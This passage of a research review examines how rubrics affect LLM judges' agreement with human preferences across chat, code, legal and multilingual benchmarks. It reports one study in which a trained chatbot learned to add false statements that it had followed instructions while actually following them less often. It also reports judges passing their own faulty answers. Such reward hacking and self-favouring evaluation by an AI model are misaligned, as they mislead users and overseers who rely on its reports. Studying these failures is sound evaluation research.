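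Some labels probably reflect correctness rather than preference. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a pair from the benchmark where the user wants a college recommendation containing the letter *p* at least 15 times. Neither answer names a college, but one has 16 *p*'s and the other has 13, and the label favours the first. A person choosing between them without counting could easily prefer the second.

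Correctness may also explain why human rubrics raised DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy so much on science and maths. An annotator who solves the problem while writing the criteria can include the solution, which makes the rubric an answer key. Chat is closer to a test of preference, and accuracy with human rubrics was 79.7% there, compared with about 90% on coding, science and maths.

The human-written criteria and the process that selected the pairs also both favored meeting the prompt's requirements over polish. The filter for misleading appearance kept pairs in which the plainer answer won, so pairs in which people chose the more elaborate answer could enter only through the other two filters. The dataset therefore had few pairs on which a rubric that directs attention away from style could be wrong.

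These objections apply less to the comparison between human and self-generated rubrics, which uses the same judges and pairs. The choice of pairs could still widen the gap between the two kinds of rubric, since a model that misses an implied requirement when judging may also miss it when writing criteria. A fairer test would have people write criteria for a random sample of ordinary pairs and compare all three conditions on that sample.

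### Selecting a model's principles with the labels

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the same judge with no principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with a filtered set. To make the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each prompt, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct label. They tested the judges on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench and on the part of PPE based on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions.

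| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard (%) | GPT-4o, IFEval (%) | Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard (%) | Gemma-2-27B, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Self-generated | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The filter uses the labels of the pairs being judged, so the bottom row indicates how much a judge could gain if it were told which of a model's principles to trust, not how well it would do on held-out pairs. GPT-4o gained less than 2 points. Gemma-2-27B gained up to 8.9 points, but it used filtered principles written by GPT-4o, so part of that improvement may come from the stronger author. Filtering also can't add a criterion that is missing from the model's principles, as the annotators for *RubricBench* could.

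Liu and colleagues then trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to write better principles. For each prompt, it writes principles, uses them to critique the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Training rewards it when the labelled answer gets the highest score and penalises it otherwise. The finished model, which wrote its principles without access to the test labels, averaged 69.9% over four sets of benchmark results, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles.

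Sampling also worked better for this model than in the *RubricBench* experiments. Adding up scores from 32 sets of principles raised its average to 71.0%, and using a second model, trained on labelled pairs, to discard weak sets raised it to 72.8%. Extra sets are evidently more useful when one model has been trained to write them and another to choose among them. On the human-preference part of PPE, however, the basic DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 64.7%, only half a point more than an ordinary LLM judge built on the same base model.

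### Later rubric generators

Several rubric generators from 2026 have been tested on *RubricBench*. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with four others, using GPT-5 mini to check each answer against the criteria. It counted only pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for the seven judges.

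| Rubric generator | Accuracy on clearly separated pairs (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| QSRG, trained on human preferences | 52.9 | 1.6 |
| OpenRubrics, trained on contrasting answers | 57.5 | 1.7 |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria repeatedly | 58.7 | 1.7 |
| Coding agent free to choose its own method | 59.3 | 1.9 |
| Rubricon | 59.8 | 1.9 |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant. All five score far below the 82% to 85% that strong judges reached with human criteria, even though this measure omits the closest comparisons.

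Rubricon has a model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then fills gaps in the rubric and removes criteria that weak answers satisfy more often than strong ones. On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, two rounds of revision raised the average rank correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.364 to 0.428. Revising a rubric against real answers can therefore improve it. This may help less on *RubricBench* because strong models also tend to write more polished answers, and many of the benchmark's preferred answers are the less polished ones.

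Effective rubrics are also hard to obtain in a specialised field like law, according to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which had models write a short rubric for each legal query before comparing the answers.

Liu and Wang trained a small rubric generator, ReVeR, which writes criteria from the prompt alone. They measured its accuracy and its overlap with the human criteria, and compared it with two earlier generators. Overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of human criteria covered with the share of generated criteria that match a human one.

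| Generator | Chat, overlap | Chat, accuracy (%) | Instruction following, overlap | Instruction following, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 22.8 | 47.7 | 32.2 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 23.6 | 49.6 | 34.9 | 50.4 |
| ReVeR, trained on examples | 32.1 | 52.7 | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| ReVeR, further trained on preferences | 27.0 | 52.3 | 38.1 | 62.1 |

ReVeR overlaps more with the human criteria and is more accurate than the earlier generators, but it also uses a different judge, which can run code to check things like word counts. Comparing the two versions of ReVeR is cleaner because they share a judge. One version's generator was trained further, with a reward whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher. After this training, overlap was 5 to 8 points lower, but accuracy had hardly changed.

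The change in the criteria helps explain this. The training gave no reward for ties, so the generator wrote fewer pass-or-fail rules and more criteria scored from 0 to 100, which rarely produce ties. The judge was less accurate on pairs decided by these graded criteria, which offset the benefit of fewer ties. On instruction following, the new rubrics often replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. Tracking preference accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in the criteria.

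## How judges apply criteria and where they fail

Even with a good rubric, a judge has to decide which criteria apply, check each answer against them, weigh the results and settle any ties. *RubricBench* gives examples of judges making mistakes at these steps when using its human-written criteria. With those criteria, the strongest judges reached about 85% accuracy. Some of the remaining errors reflect labels that no rubric could predict. But people using the same criteria matched the labels more often than Gemini did, so part of the shortfall comes from how judges apply the criteria.

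### From criteria to a verdict

A rubric written for a whole dataset contains many criteria that are irrelevant to a given prompt, which the judge has to ignore. Criteria written for a single prompt avoid this problem, but a judge can still treat a requirement as optional. In one benchmark pair about code that spaces planets apart, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. Answer A supplied the whole function, while answer B supplied a patch and a separate alternative. The judge noted that B failed the requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

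A judge can also assess an answer correctly but record the wrong verdict. Han and Kim tested a criterion for medical conversations that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that one answer failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Rewording such criteria so that "yes" always describes the wanted behaviour might prevent some of these errors.

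After checking the criteria, the judge has to weigh them. Another prompt in *RubricBench* asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, and both the format and the real player were must-haves. Answer A was a screenplay with an invented quarterback. Answer B named a real one but placed him in college football and wasn't a screenplay. The judge chose A because it met four of the five criteria. *RubricBench* presents this as a failure to follow the rubric's priorities, but the choice itself seems reasonable because A also does better on the two must-haves.

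Counting the criteria each answer meets can favor the worse answer, as in the example where a wrong answer outscored "Canberra" by meeting two style criteria. To prevent this, a must-have criterion must outweigh all the optional criteria combined, or the judge must compare the must-haves first. *RubricBench* proposes marking some criteria as binding or giving each an explicit weight.

People don't seem to count criteria equally either. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used a dataset in which experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well it followed instructions, and also answered a yes/no question about each part of the instruction. Ranking the answers by their share of "yes" verdicts agreed only moderately with ranking them by overall score (Kendall's tau of 0.534). Some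 of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency in the experts' scoring. Still, a judge that ranked answers this way would often disagree with the experts' overall scores, even if it reproduced every yes/no verdict.

Short lists of yes/no criteria also produce many ties. If each answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five criteria, the two totals are equal on 32% of pairs. With ten criteria, they still tie on 22%. In a *RubricBench* pair about hydration advice, both answers met every criterion and the rubric had no rule for breaking ties, so the judge chose the answer it thought closer to "healthy hydration practices", a standard that wasn't in the rubric. On pairs like this, the rubric can add little to the judge's accuracy.

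Sometimes neither answer is acceptable. For the request to convert every SQL query to MongoDB, one answer didn't compile, and the other compiled but left the conversion as comments. The judge chose the second because it treated compiling as the central requirement. The benchmark's researchers call this resistance to rejection, because the rubric implied that an answer without a working conversion should fail. However, a judge that must output A or B can't reject both. To allow rejection, a study needs a third verdict and a rule for scoring it against labels that always identify a winner.

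### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Rubrics help more when a judge sees one answer at a time than when it sees two. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) measured this with answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded two answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, fit with local language and culture, or accuracy about local matters. Eight models then graded about 1,770 of these pairs, with and without a rubric describing what earns each grade.

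The researchers inferred the judges' preferences from the two grades as a win, loss or tie, so random guessing would score about 33%. They also calculated macro-F1, which measures how well the judge assigns the five grades, weighting each grade equally however rare it is.

When judges graded answers separately, the rubric added an average of 4.3 points to macro-F1 and 2.5 to preference accuracy. When they graded both answers together, it added roughly 1 point to each. The table averages the eight models' individual results, so its figures differ slightly from these.

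| | Macro-F1, no rubric | Macro-F1, rubric | Gain | Preference accuracy, no rubric (%) | Preference accuracy, rubric (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 22.3 | 26.5 | +4.3 | 39.1 | 41.5 | +2.4 |
| Both answers together | 35.2 | 35.9 | +0.7 | 55.8 | 56.8 | +1.0 |

To grade an answer on its own, a judge needs a fixed idea of what separates a 3 from a 4, which a rubric provides. A second answer also helps by giving the judge something to compare. If one greeting sounds more natural than the other, the judge can give it a higher grade without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. Adding the second answer raised preference accuracy by almost 17 points, even without a rubric. Judges given three graded examples instead were on average 15.1 points less accurate than those that saw both answers.

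Part of the advantage may come from matching the annotators' procedure, since they also saw both answers side by side. The rubrics should also help because they came from the annotation guidelines. Even so, they changed individual models' preference accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.1 points when the models saw both answers. If a rubric changes whether the judge is right on 20% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so most of these changes could be noise. The average gain of 1 point is similar to the small gains on general preference datasets, where judges also see both answers.

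A judge can also reach different verdicts when it scores answers separately than when it compares them directly. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 68.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 32.5% when both answers came from the same model. A gain measured with separate scores therefore may not carry over to direct comparisons.

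### Splitting a judgement into smaller parts

Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that judging one criterion is simpler than giving an overall score, which makes the judge combine many considerations at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also has judges check one criterion at a time in its main runs, to avoid halo effects, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the verdicts on others.

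On the instruction-following dataset, Huynh and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people much more when they answered each yes/no question about an answer in a separate prompt. GPT-4o's agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.167 with all the questions in one prompt to 0.464 with separate prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.166 to 0.445. Both models had answered "yes" too often when all the questions were in one prompt.

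On student essays, the effect was smaller and less consistent. For one essay task, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more on content when it scored all the criteria together (0.696) than when it scored them separately (0.673). Its agreement on language was higher when it scored the criteria separately (0.627, compared with 0.595 together).

Separate criteria didn't consistently beat a single overall score. For instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a simple share of "yes" verdicts ignores how much each question matters. But the two figures are based on different human scores, so they don't establish that weighting caused the difference.

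Many comparisons of this kind change the wording and the amount of instruction along with the format. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, kept the judge, inputs and level of detail the same. The judge decided whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a candidate answer. A candidate answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported.

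One prompt had the judge split the candidate answer into separate claims and check each against the reference. A second had it apply a rubric as a whole, covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. A third had it split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate answer covered each one. The table shows accuracy on two datasets of 400 candidate answers.

| Judge | Dataset | Candidate split (%) | Whole rubric (%) | Reference split (%) |
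|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | ASQA | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | ASQA | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | ASQA | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

On ASQA, half the candidates contained only half of the reference's answers. Every claim in such a candidate can be correct, so checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what is missing. When prompted to check this way, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete candidates. Using the whole rubric beat checking claims one by one by 7.25 to 15.5 points across the judges, including Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only on the first two prompts. In a smaller test, the gap remained even when the claim-checking prompt asked for completeness.

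Splitting the reference worked best on ASQA because it gave the judge a list of what the answer should contain, but it used 28% to 29% more tokens than the whole rubric. On TruthfulQA, where wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the whole rubric with every judge.

These results concern completeness and factual support rather than people's preferences. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand, treating some correct but incomplete answers as fully supported. Each judge then agreed with the labels on one or two more answers when it split the candidate answer than when it used the whole rubric. Checking for omissions would similarly do little to help a judge predict the preferences of an annotator who doesn't mind them.

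The study split answers and references rather than rubrics, but the same reasoning applies to criteria. Criteria written from the task resemble a split reference because they state in advance what a good answer needs. They should help most when the answers leave out different things and annotators care about what is missing. Dividing a vague criterion into smaller vague ones adds no such information. When Han and Kim merely presented the SummEval rubric as a list of smaller criteria, judges agreed with one another slightly less, and their agreement with experts didn't detectably improve.

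### Adding examples and context

Rubric edits seem to help when they show the judge how the human annotators used the scale. In the essay experiments, Huynh and colleagues gave the judges context, three scored examples and a separate prompt for each criterion, while the human scores stayed the same. GPT-4o then agreed with people more on every criterion than it had when given the original rubric in a single prompt. On word choice, for example, its agreement rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Separate prompts alone raised it only to 0.452, so most of this improvement came from the examples and context.

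The same edits were less reliable for Llama 3.1 70B. Its agreement on word choice fell from 0.547 with separate prompts alone to 0.507 with the examples and context added. On the instruction-following questions, the additions hardly affected GPT-4o and slightly lowered Llama's agreement. This may be because those examples concerned other instructions and different questions, whereas the essay examples responded to the same task as the essay being scored.

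Including more examples in a rubric doesn't always help the judge. The original essay rubrics for overall scores included 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first task's examples came with explanations, which may have made them more useful to keep.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that more complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement, but that conclusion rests on three essay tasks that differ in other ways. All their conditions use a rubric, so the improvements don't show a gain over a judge without one. Scored examples may help by showing the judge how people scored, which clearer wording alone can't do.

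### Consistent verdicts and accurate verdicts

A rubric can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested consistency on 650 questions with six answers each. Judges compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers measured how often a judge's preference changed when the order was swapped, and how many verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking of the six answers.

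Feng and colleagues then had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs. The first kind of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a 16.1% drop would take a judge from being inconsistent on 40% of pairs to about 34%. Feng and colleagues conclude that unaided judges change their standards depending on which two answers they see, and call this "situational preference".

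Less consistent models also made more errors on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 across 13 models. But a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that making a particular judge more consistent will make it more accurate.

A rubric can make a judge more consistent but less accurate at predicting human preferences. Suppose people rank three answers Z, Y, X, from best to worst. An unaided judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These verdicts are inconsistent, but the last one agrees with people. With a rubric, the judge ranks the answers X, Y, Z, so its verdicts are consistent but disagree with people on all three pairs. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would also be consistent, whatever people thought of the answers.

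In an October 2026 experiment by Han and Kim, rewriting the disputed SummEval criteria raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha). Editing the same number of other criteria barely changed it. Agreement with the experts didn't detectably improve, but the study didn't test for equivalence, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

A likely reason is that the model editing the rubric lacked information about what the experts had meant. If a criterion is that a summary should be "relevant", one reader may look for the article's main point and another may penalise every minor detail. A rewrite can make all the judges adopt one interpretation, but without human labels or the original instructions, the model has no way to identify the one the experts used. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous criteria, then using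 a small set of human labels to resolve them.

Whether judges agree with each other is also a separate question from whether each judge is consistent with itself. After the edits, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite varied less between repeated runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied more. Opus gave different scores in 8.6% of comparisons between runs before the edits and 11.3% afterwards.

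### Judges still favour their own answers

Rubrics reduce a judge's room for favouritism but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion, and compared the rate for its own answers with the rate for answers from unrelated models.

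On coding tests, most judges were more lenient towards their own answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own incorrect answers as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. This gap may partly reflect repeated errors rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while judging. On the instruction-following criteria, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

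On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Pombal and colleagues had no verified answers for this benchmark, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. The bias was greater for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also greater for criteria that describe a fault, where a "yes" lowers the score.

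The bias was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked each answer against criteria. Checking criteria one at a time produced slightly more bias than checking them all together, so the separate prompts that helped in Huynh and colleagues' study may slightly increase bias when a judge assesses its own answers.

For preference pairs, self-preference matters most when the judge or a related model wrote one of the answers. It will lower accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the other answer. Using a judge from an unrelated family avoids the most direct form of this bias. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The reduction depended mainly on including accurate judges, and less on how many families they came from.

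## Which preference tasks benefit and which do not

Written guidance has clearly improved an LLM judge's predictions of which program people prefer, and it has helped some small judges recognise proper refusals. It has made almost no difference on general chat. The evidence on legal work, research plans and cultural questions is less direct, because the main studies compare two ways of judging, or compare judges with people, instead of testing one judge with and without a rubric.

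### Requirements that a judge can check

A rule such as "use fewer than 200 words" leaves no room for taste, whereas "be engaging" leaves plenty. Liu and Wang built this difference into ReVeR, their rubric generator. It marks each criterion as a hard rule, which an answer either meets or fails, or as a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. An answer's total is

number of hard rules met + (average principle score)/101

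The second term is always below 1, so the answer that meets more hard rules wins. The principles matter only when both answers meet the same number of hard rules.

The judge was much more accurate when hard rules decided the verdict than when principles did. On *RubricBench*'s instruction-following pairs, it matched 75.8% of the labels with hard rules deciding and 43.4% with principles. After the generator was trained further on preferences, those figures were 77.1% and 46.5%. On chat pairs, the further-trained version matched 58.5% with hard rules and 49.5% with principles.

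The 32-point gap on instruction following is well outside the margin of error of about 18 points, even though the benchmark has only 123 such pairs. The gap on chat could be due to chance. The comparison also favours hard rules, because principles decide only the pairs on which the hard rules tie, and those pairs may be harder. Many of the benchmark's rejected answers also look more polished than the preferred ones, and a principle about clarity or organisation could reward this. Principles did somewhat better across all the benchmarks in the paper, where they favoured the preferred answer in 58% to 59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules.

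The right criteria also seem to matter more when the requirements are explicit. On instruction following, the judge was right on 37.0% of pairs when the further-trained generator's rubric covered none of the human-written criteria, 63.6% when it covered two, and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many criteria the rubric covered.

Even a hard rule helps only if the judge can check it. In the college example, where the answer had to contain the letter *p* at least 15 times, ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a short program and chose the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an earlier system, wrote the same rule, but its judge only read the answers and chose the one with 13 *p*'s all six times.

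A statement in an answer that it follows the instructions can also mislead a judge that only reads the answer. Liu and Wang trained a chatbot using Rubric-ARM's verdicts as the reward. After training, 56 of its 541 test answers ended with a statement that it had followed the instructions, up from 1 before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

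All these systems use a rubric, so their results show which criteria are reliable, not how much a rubric adds. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* compares judging with and without self-written principles, and reports almost no difference on prompts with checkable instructions. This makes sense, because the judge can already read the requirement in the user's prompt. It often can't count words or letters reliably, and a rubric doesn't fix that.

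### Code

Two programs can both run correctly but differ in appearance, ease of use, and how well they match what the person had in mind. The BigCodeReward dataset records people's choices between programs for web pages, games, diagrams, scientific computing and other tasks. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić et al., 2026) uses it to test whether written guidance makes a judge agree with those choices more often. The main judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the code along with any screenshots or program output, and answers A, B or tie. People called about 12% of the pairs a tie, and a judge that always chose A would score 45%.

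The study used a fifth of the dataset to write the guidance and the other 3,785 pairs to test it. For each training pair, the judge gave a verdict and its reasons. A model then suggested why the annotator had voted the same way or differently, based on the annotator's separate votes on aspects such as correctness, maintainability and visual design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised where the judge's priorities repeatedly differed from people's in these records, producing general guidance for every task and further guidance for each category. According to one version of the creative coding guidance, for example, people put visual correctness and interactivity above code structure and efficiency.

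The table shows the effect of adding this guidance to a plain prompt, and of building a more elaborate method that also writes criteria for each pair. Each row that begins with "plus" includes everything in the row above it.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Change from plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one overall verdict | 60.4 | – |
| Plain prompt with general guidance | 63.3 | +2.9 |
| Plus category guidance | 64.4 | +4.0 |
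| Criteria, each answer scored separately | 55.0 | −5.4 |
| Criteria, answers compared on each one | 61.8 | +1.4 |
| Plus finer criteria where the answers tied | 62.2 | +1.8 |
| Plus general guidance | 63.6 | +3.2 |
| Plus removal of verdicts that change with answer order | 64.6 | +4.2 |
| Plus category guidance | 66.3 | +5.9 |

Adding the guidance raised accuracy by 4.0 points when the judge, pairs and kind of verdict stayed the same. Li and colleagues give no error bars, but even if the guidance changed 30% of the verdicts, the margin of error would be only about 1.7 points. The plain prompt used as the baseline may already have named some general qualities, since the paper describes judges of this kind as using "fixed or implicit criteria". If so, the 4.0 points measure how much guidance learned from people's choices improves on generic criteria, and the gain over a judge given no criteria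 could be different.

Criteria without the guidance helped much less. Five existing methods for generating them scored between 48.1% and 55.0%, all below the plain prompt. They check each answer separately and then compare totals, which can miss the difference that decided a person's choice. If both web pages have a working menu, both pass that criterion, even if one menu is much easier to use. Having the judge compare the two answers on each criterion raised accuracy from 55.0% to 61.8%. *MENLO* likewise found judges far more accurate when they saw both answers.

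The guidance and the criteria seem to help in different ways. The guidance alone added 4.0 points, the criteria alone added 1.8, and the full method added 5.9, almost exactly their sum. However, the criteria take much more compute, because the full method uses about 20 per pair and judges each in both orders, while the guidance only makes one prompt longer.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the category guidance did more than identify the type of task for the judge. The full method scored 64.6% without a slot for the guidance, 64.9% with an empty slot, and 66.3% with the real text. The content of the guidance therefore accounts for most of the gain, 1.4 of the 1.7 points.

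These gains are larger than those from learned principles on general datasets, probably because of how Li and colleagues found the guidance. Methods such as Inverse CAI look for principles that explain the labels, and many of those repeat what the judge has already learned, whereas Li and colleagues looked for differences between the judge's reasons and people's. The task may also matter, since a language model may respond more readily to tidy code than to what a user sees on the screen. Li and colleagues tested the method only on code, so their results can't show how much each explanation contributes.

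Without any changes, the guidance also raised the plain judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 67.7% on a second dataset, WebDevJudge, which consists of choices between web pages. This suggests that the guidance describes something people generally want from programs, not just the habits of BigCodeReward's annotators. However, it added only 0.7 points to the method that already used criteria.

On BigCodeReward, the full method also helped two other judges. With guidance from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4-31B improved from 57.7% to 63.7% and Kimi-VL-A3B from 46.5% to 60.7%. Kimi-VL-A3B had started barely above the 45% that a judge would score by always choosing A. Guidance that each judge wrote for itself improved their scores by 6.8 and 10.4 points, respectively.

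A judge can reach the correct verdict without good reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to print Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on itself and its two neighbours. The plain judge preferred program A for its simplicity. The full method preferred program B for its colours, its handling of the edges and similar features, and the paper treats B as the better answer. But B also got credit under one criterion for letting the user change settings while it runs, which neither program does.

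None of the five criteria in the paper's summary covers whether the rule itself is correct. Program A's update function, as printed there, is wrong for three of the eight possible combinations of neighbours, so it would draw a single mark moving diagonally across the screen instead of Rule 30's pattern.

### Expert work

Legal work seems well suited to rubrics, since experts can write down what a good memo or contract clause needs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, ran the study of 51 practising attorneys that the *SoK* review describes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

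The mean rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster: each took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The correlations pool many attorneys' judgments on each task, which makes the difference look larger than it is for any one attorney. Individual attorneys ranked the better answer first in 66.9% of comparisons and 54.2% of pairs of rubric scores. With 17 independent judgments per pair, about the average here, a majority would be right 93% of the time using comparisons and 63% using rubric scores.

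Length explains much of the advantage. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues took 300 pairs that 12 of the attorneys had already judged, replaced the weaker answer in each with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had the same attorneys judge the pairs again. The attorneys now chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

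Suppose that length adds *L* to the excellent answer's chance of winning when it is longer and subtracts *L* when it is shorter, and that all other differences add *Q*. Then

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703

0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

so *L* is 0.133 and *Q* is 0.070. About 66% of the original advantage above chance is therefore associated with length, although the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%. If neither answer had the advantage of length, attorneys would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions and risks.

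All eight LLM judges in the study also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the better answer in 89.0% of comparisons, but its rubric scores ranked the better answer higher in only 46.5% of pairs. A judge with a strong preference for long answers would score very well on these pairs, so the 89.0% does not show that Claude judges legal work better than attorneys, who scored 66.9%.

The rubrics did badly partly because their criteria rarely distinguished better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared attorneys' scores on individual criteria, answers of different quality received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. GPT-5.4 also deducted more points from better answers. Its average positive points rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions for faults such as irrelevant material rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals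 were almost equal and excellent answers had the lowest. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the attorneys' results.

The study uses the rubric in place of direct comparison, so it does not show whether an attorney or an LLM judge would compare two memos more accurately with a list of the issues they should cover. Yang and colleagues suggest this combination for future work. The study also scores judgments against the quality that Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to produce, whereas preference accuracy measures agreement with people's choices.

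Research plans are another case where sensible criteria only weakly distinguish better answers from worse ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had language models extract research goals and criteria from published papers. Machine-learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The experts then compared plans from a model before and after training with rubrics made of such criteria. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, but marked 79.8% of the criteria as satisfied for those plans and 73.8% for the original model's. Goel and colleagues note that the experts were lenient, often accepting a criterion that a plan addressed imperfectly.

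Three strong models judged the plans under the same guidelines as the experts and agreed with them only modestly. Cohen's kappa between the two groups' majority verdicts was 0.297, which is better than chance but leaves a lot of disagreement about individual plans. This figure does not measure how much the guidelines helped the models.

### Subjective qualities

Judges with rubrics agree with people more on some qualities than on others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers, in eight Indian languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Judges and people rated each answer on its own for task quality (whether it met the task's verifiable requirements), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The table gives average correlations between individual raters.

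| Quality | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as share of human level | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.349 |

On the last two qualities, which the paper classes as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as closely as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The judges therefore share a standard that differs from the human one. Averaging several judges' scores moves the result towards that standard, so it doesn't bring the scores much closer to people's.

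If each rater's scores are treated as a vector, the angle between two raters' vectors is the arccosine of the absolute value of their correlation, so closer agreement means a smaller angle. On task quality, LLM judges were on average 4.3 degrees further than a person from the mean of two other people's ratings. On the two subjective qualities, they were 11.0 and 9.3 degrees further. Because the angles are calculated from the correlations, they show the same pattern and aren't separate evidence.

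The choice of human benchmark can change whether a judge appears better than a person. If researchers compared a judge with the average rating of all three people, its correlation on task quality would be 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two individuals, but only because an average is less noisy than one person's rating. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by comparing judges and people with the same kind of target.

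The contrast rests on only one objective quality and two subjective ones. Hallucinations are an odd example of a subjective quality, since whether a claim is false doesn't depend on the rater. A judge may do worse on them because it can't verify local facts, in which case a reliable source would help more than a clearer rubric. The gap remained even with rubrics, but the judges always had them, so the results don't measure how much the rubrics helped.

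*MENLO* tested judges with and without a rubric on qualities such as fluency, tone and local fit. The rubric added about 1 point when the judges saw both answers. Where people's tastes differ, written personas have also been less reliable than examples of a person's past choices.

### Safety, health and stories

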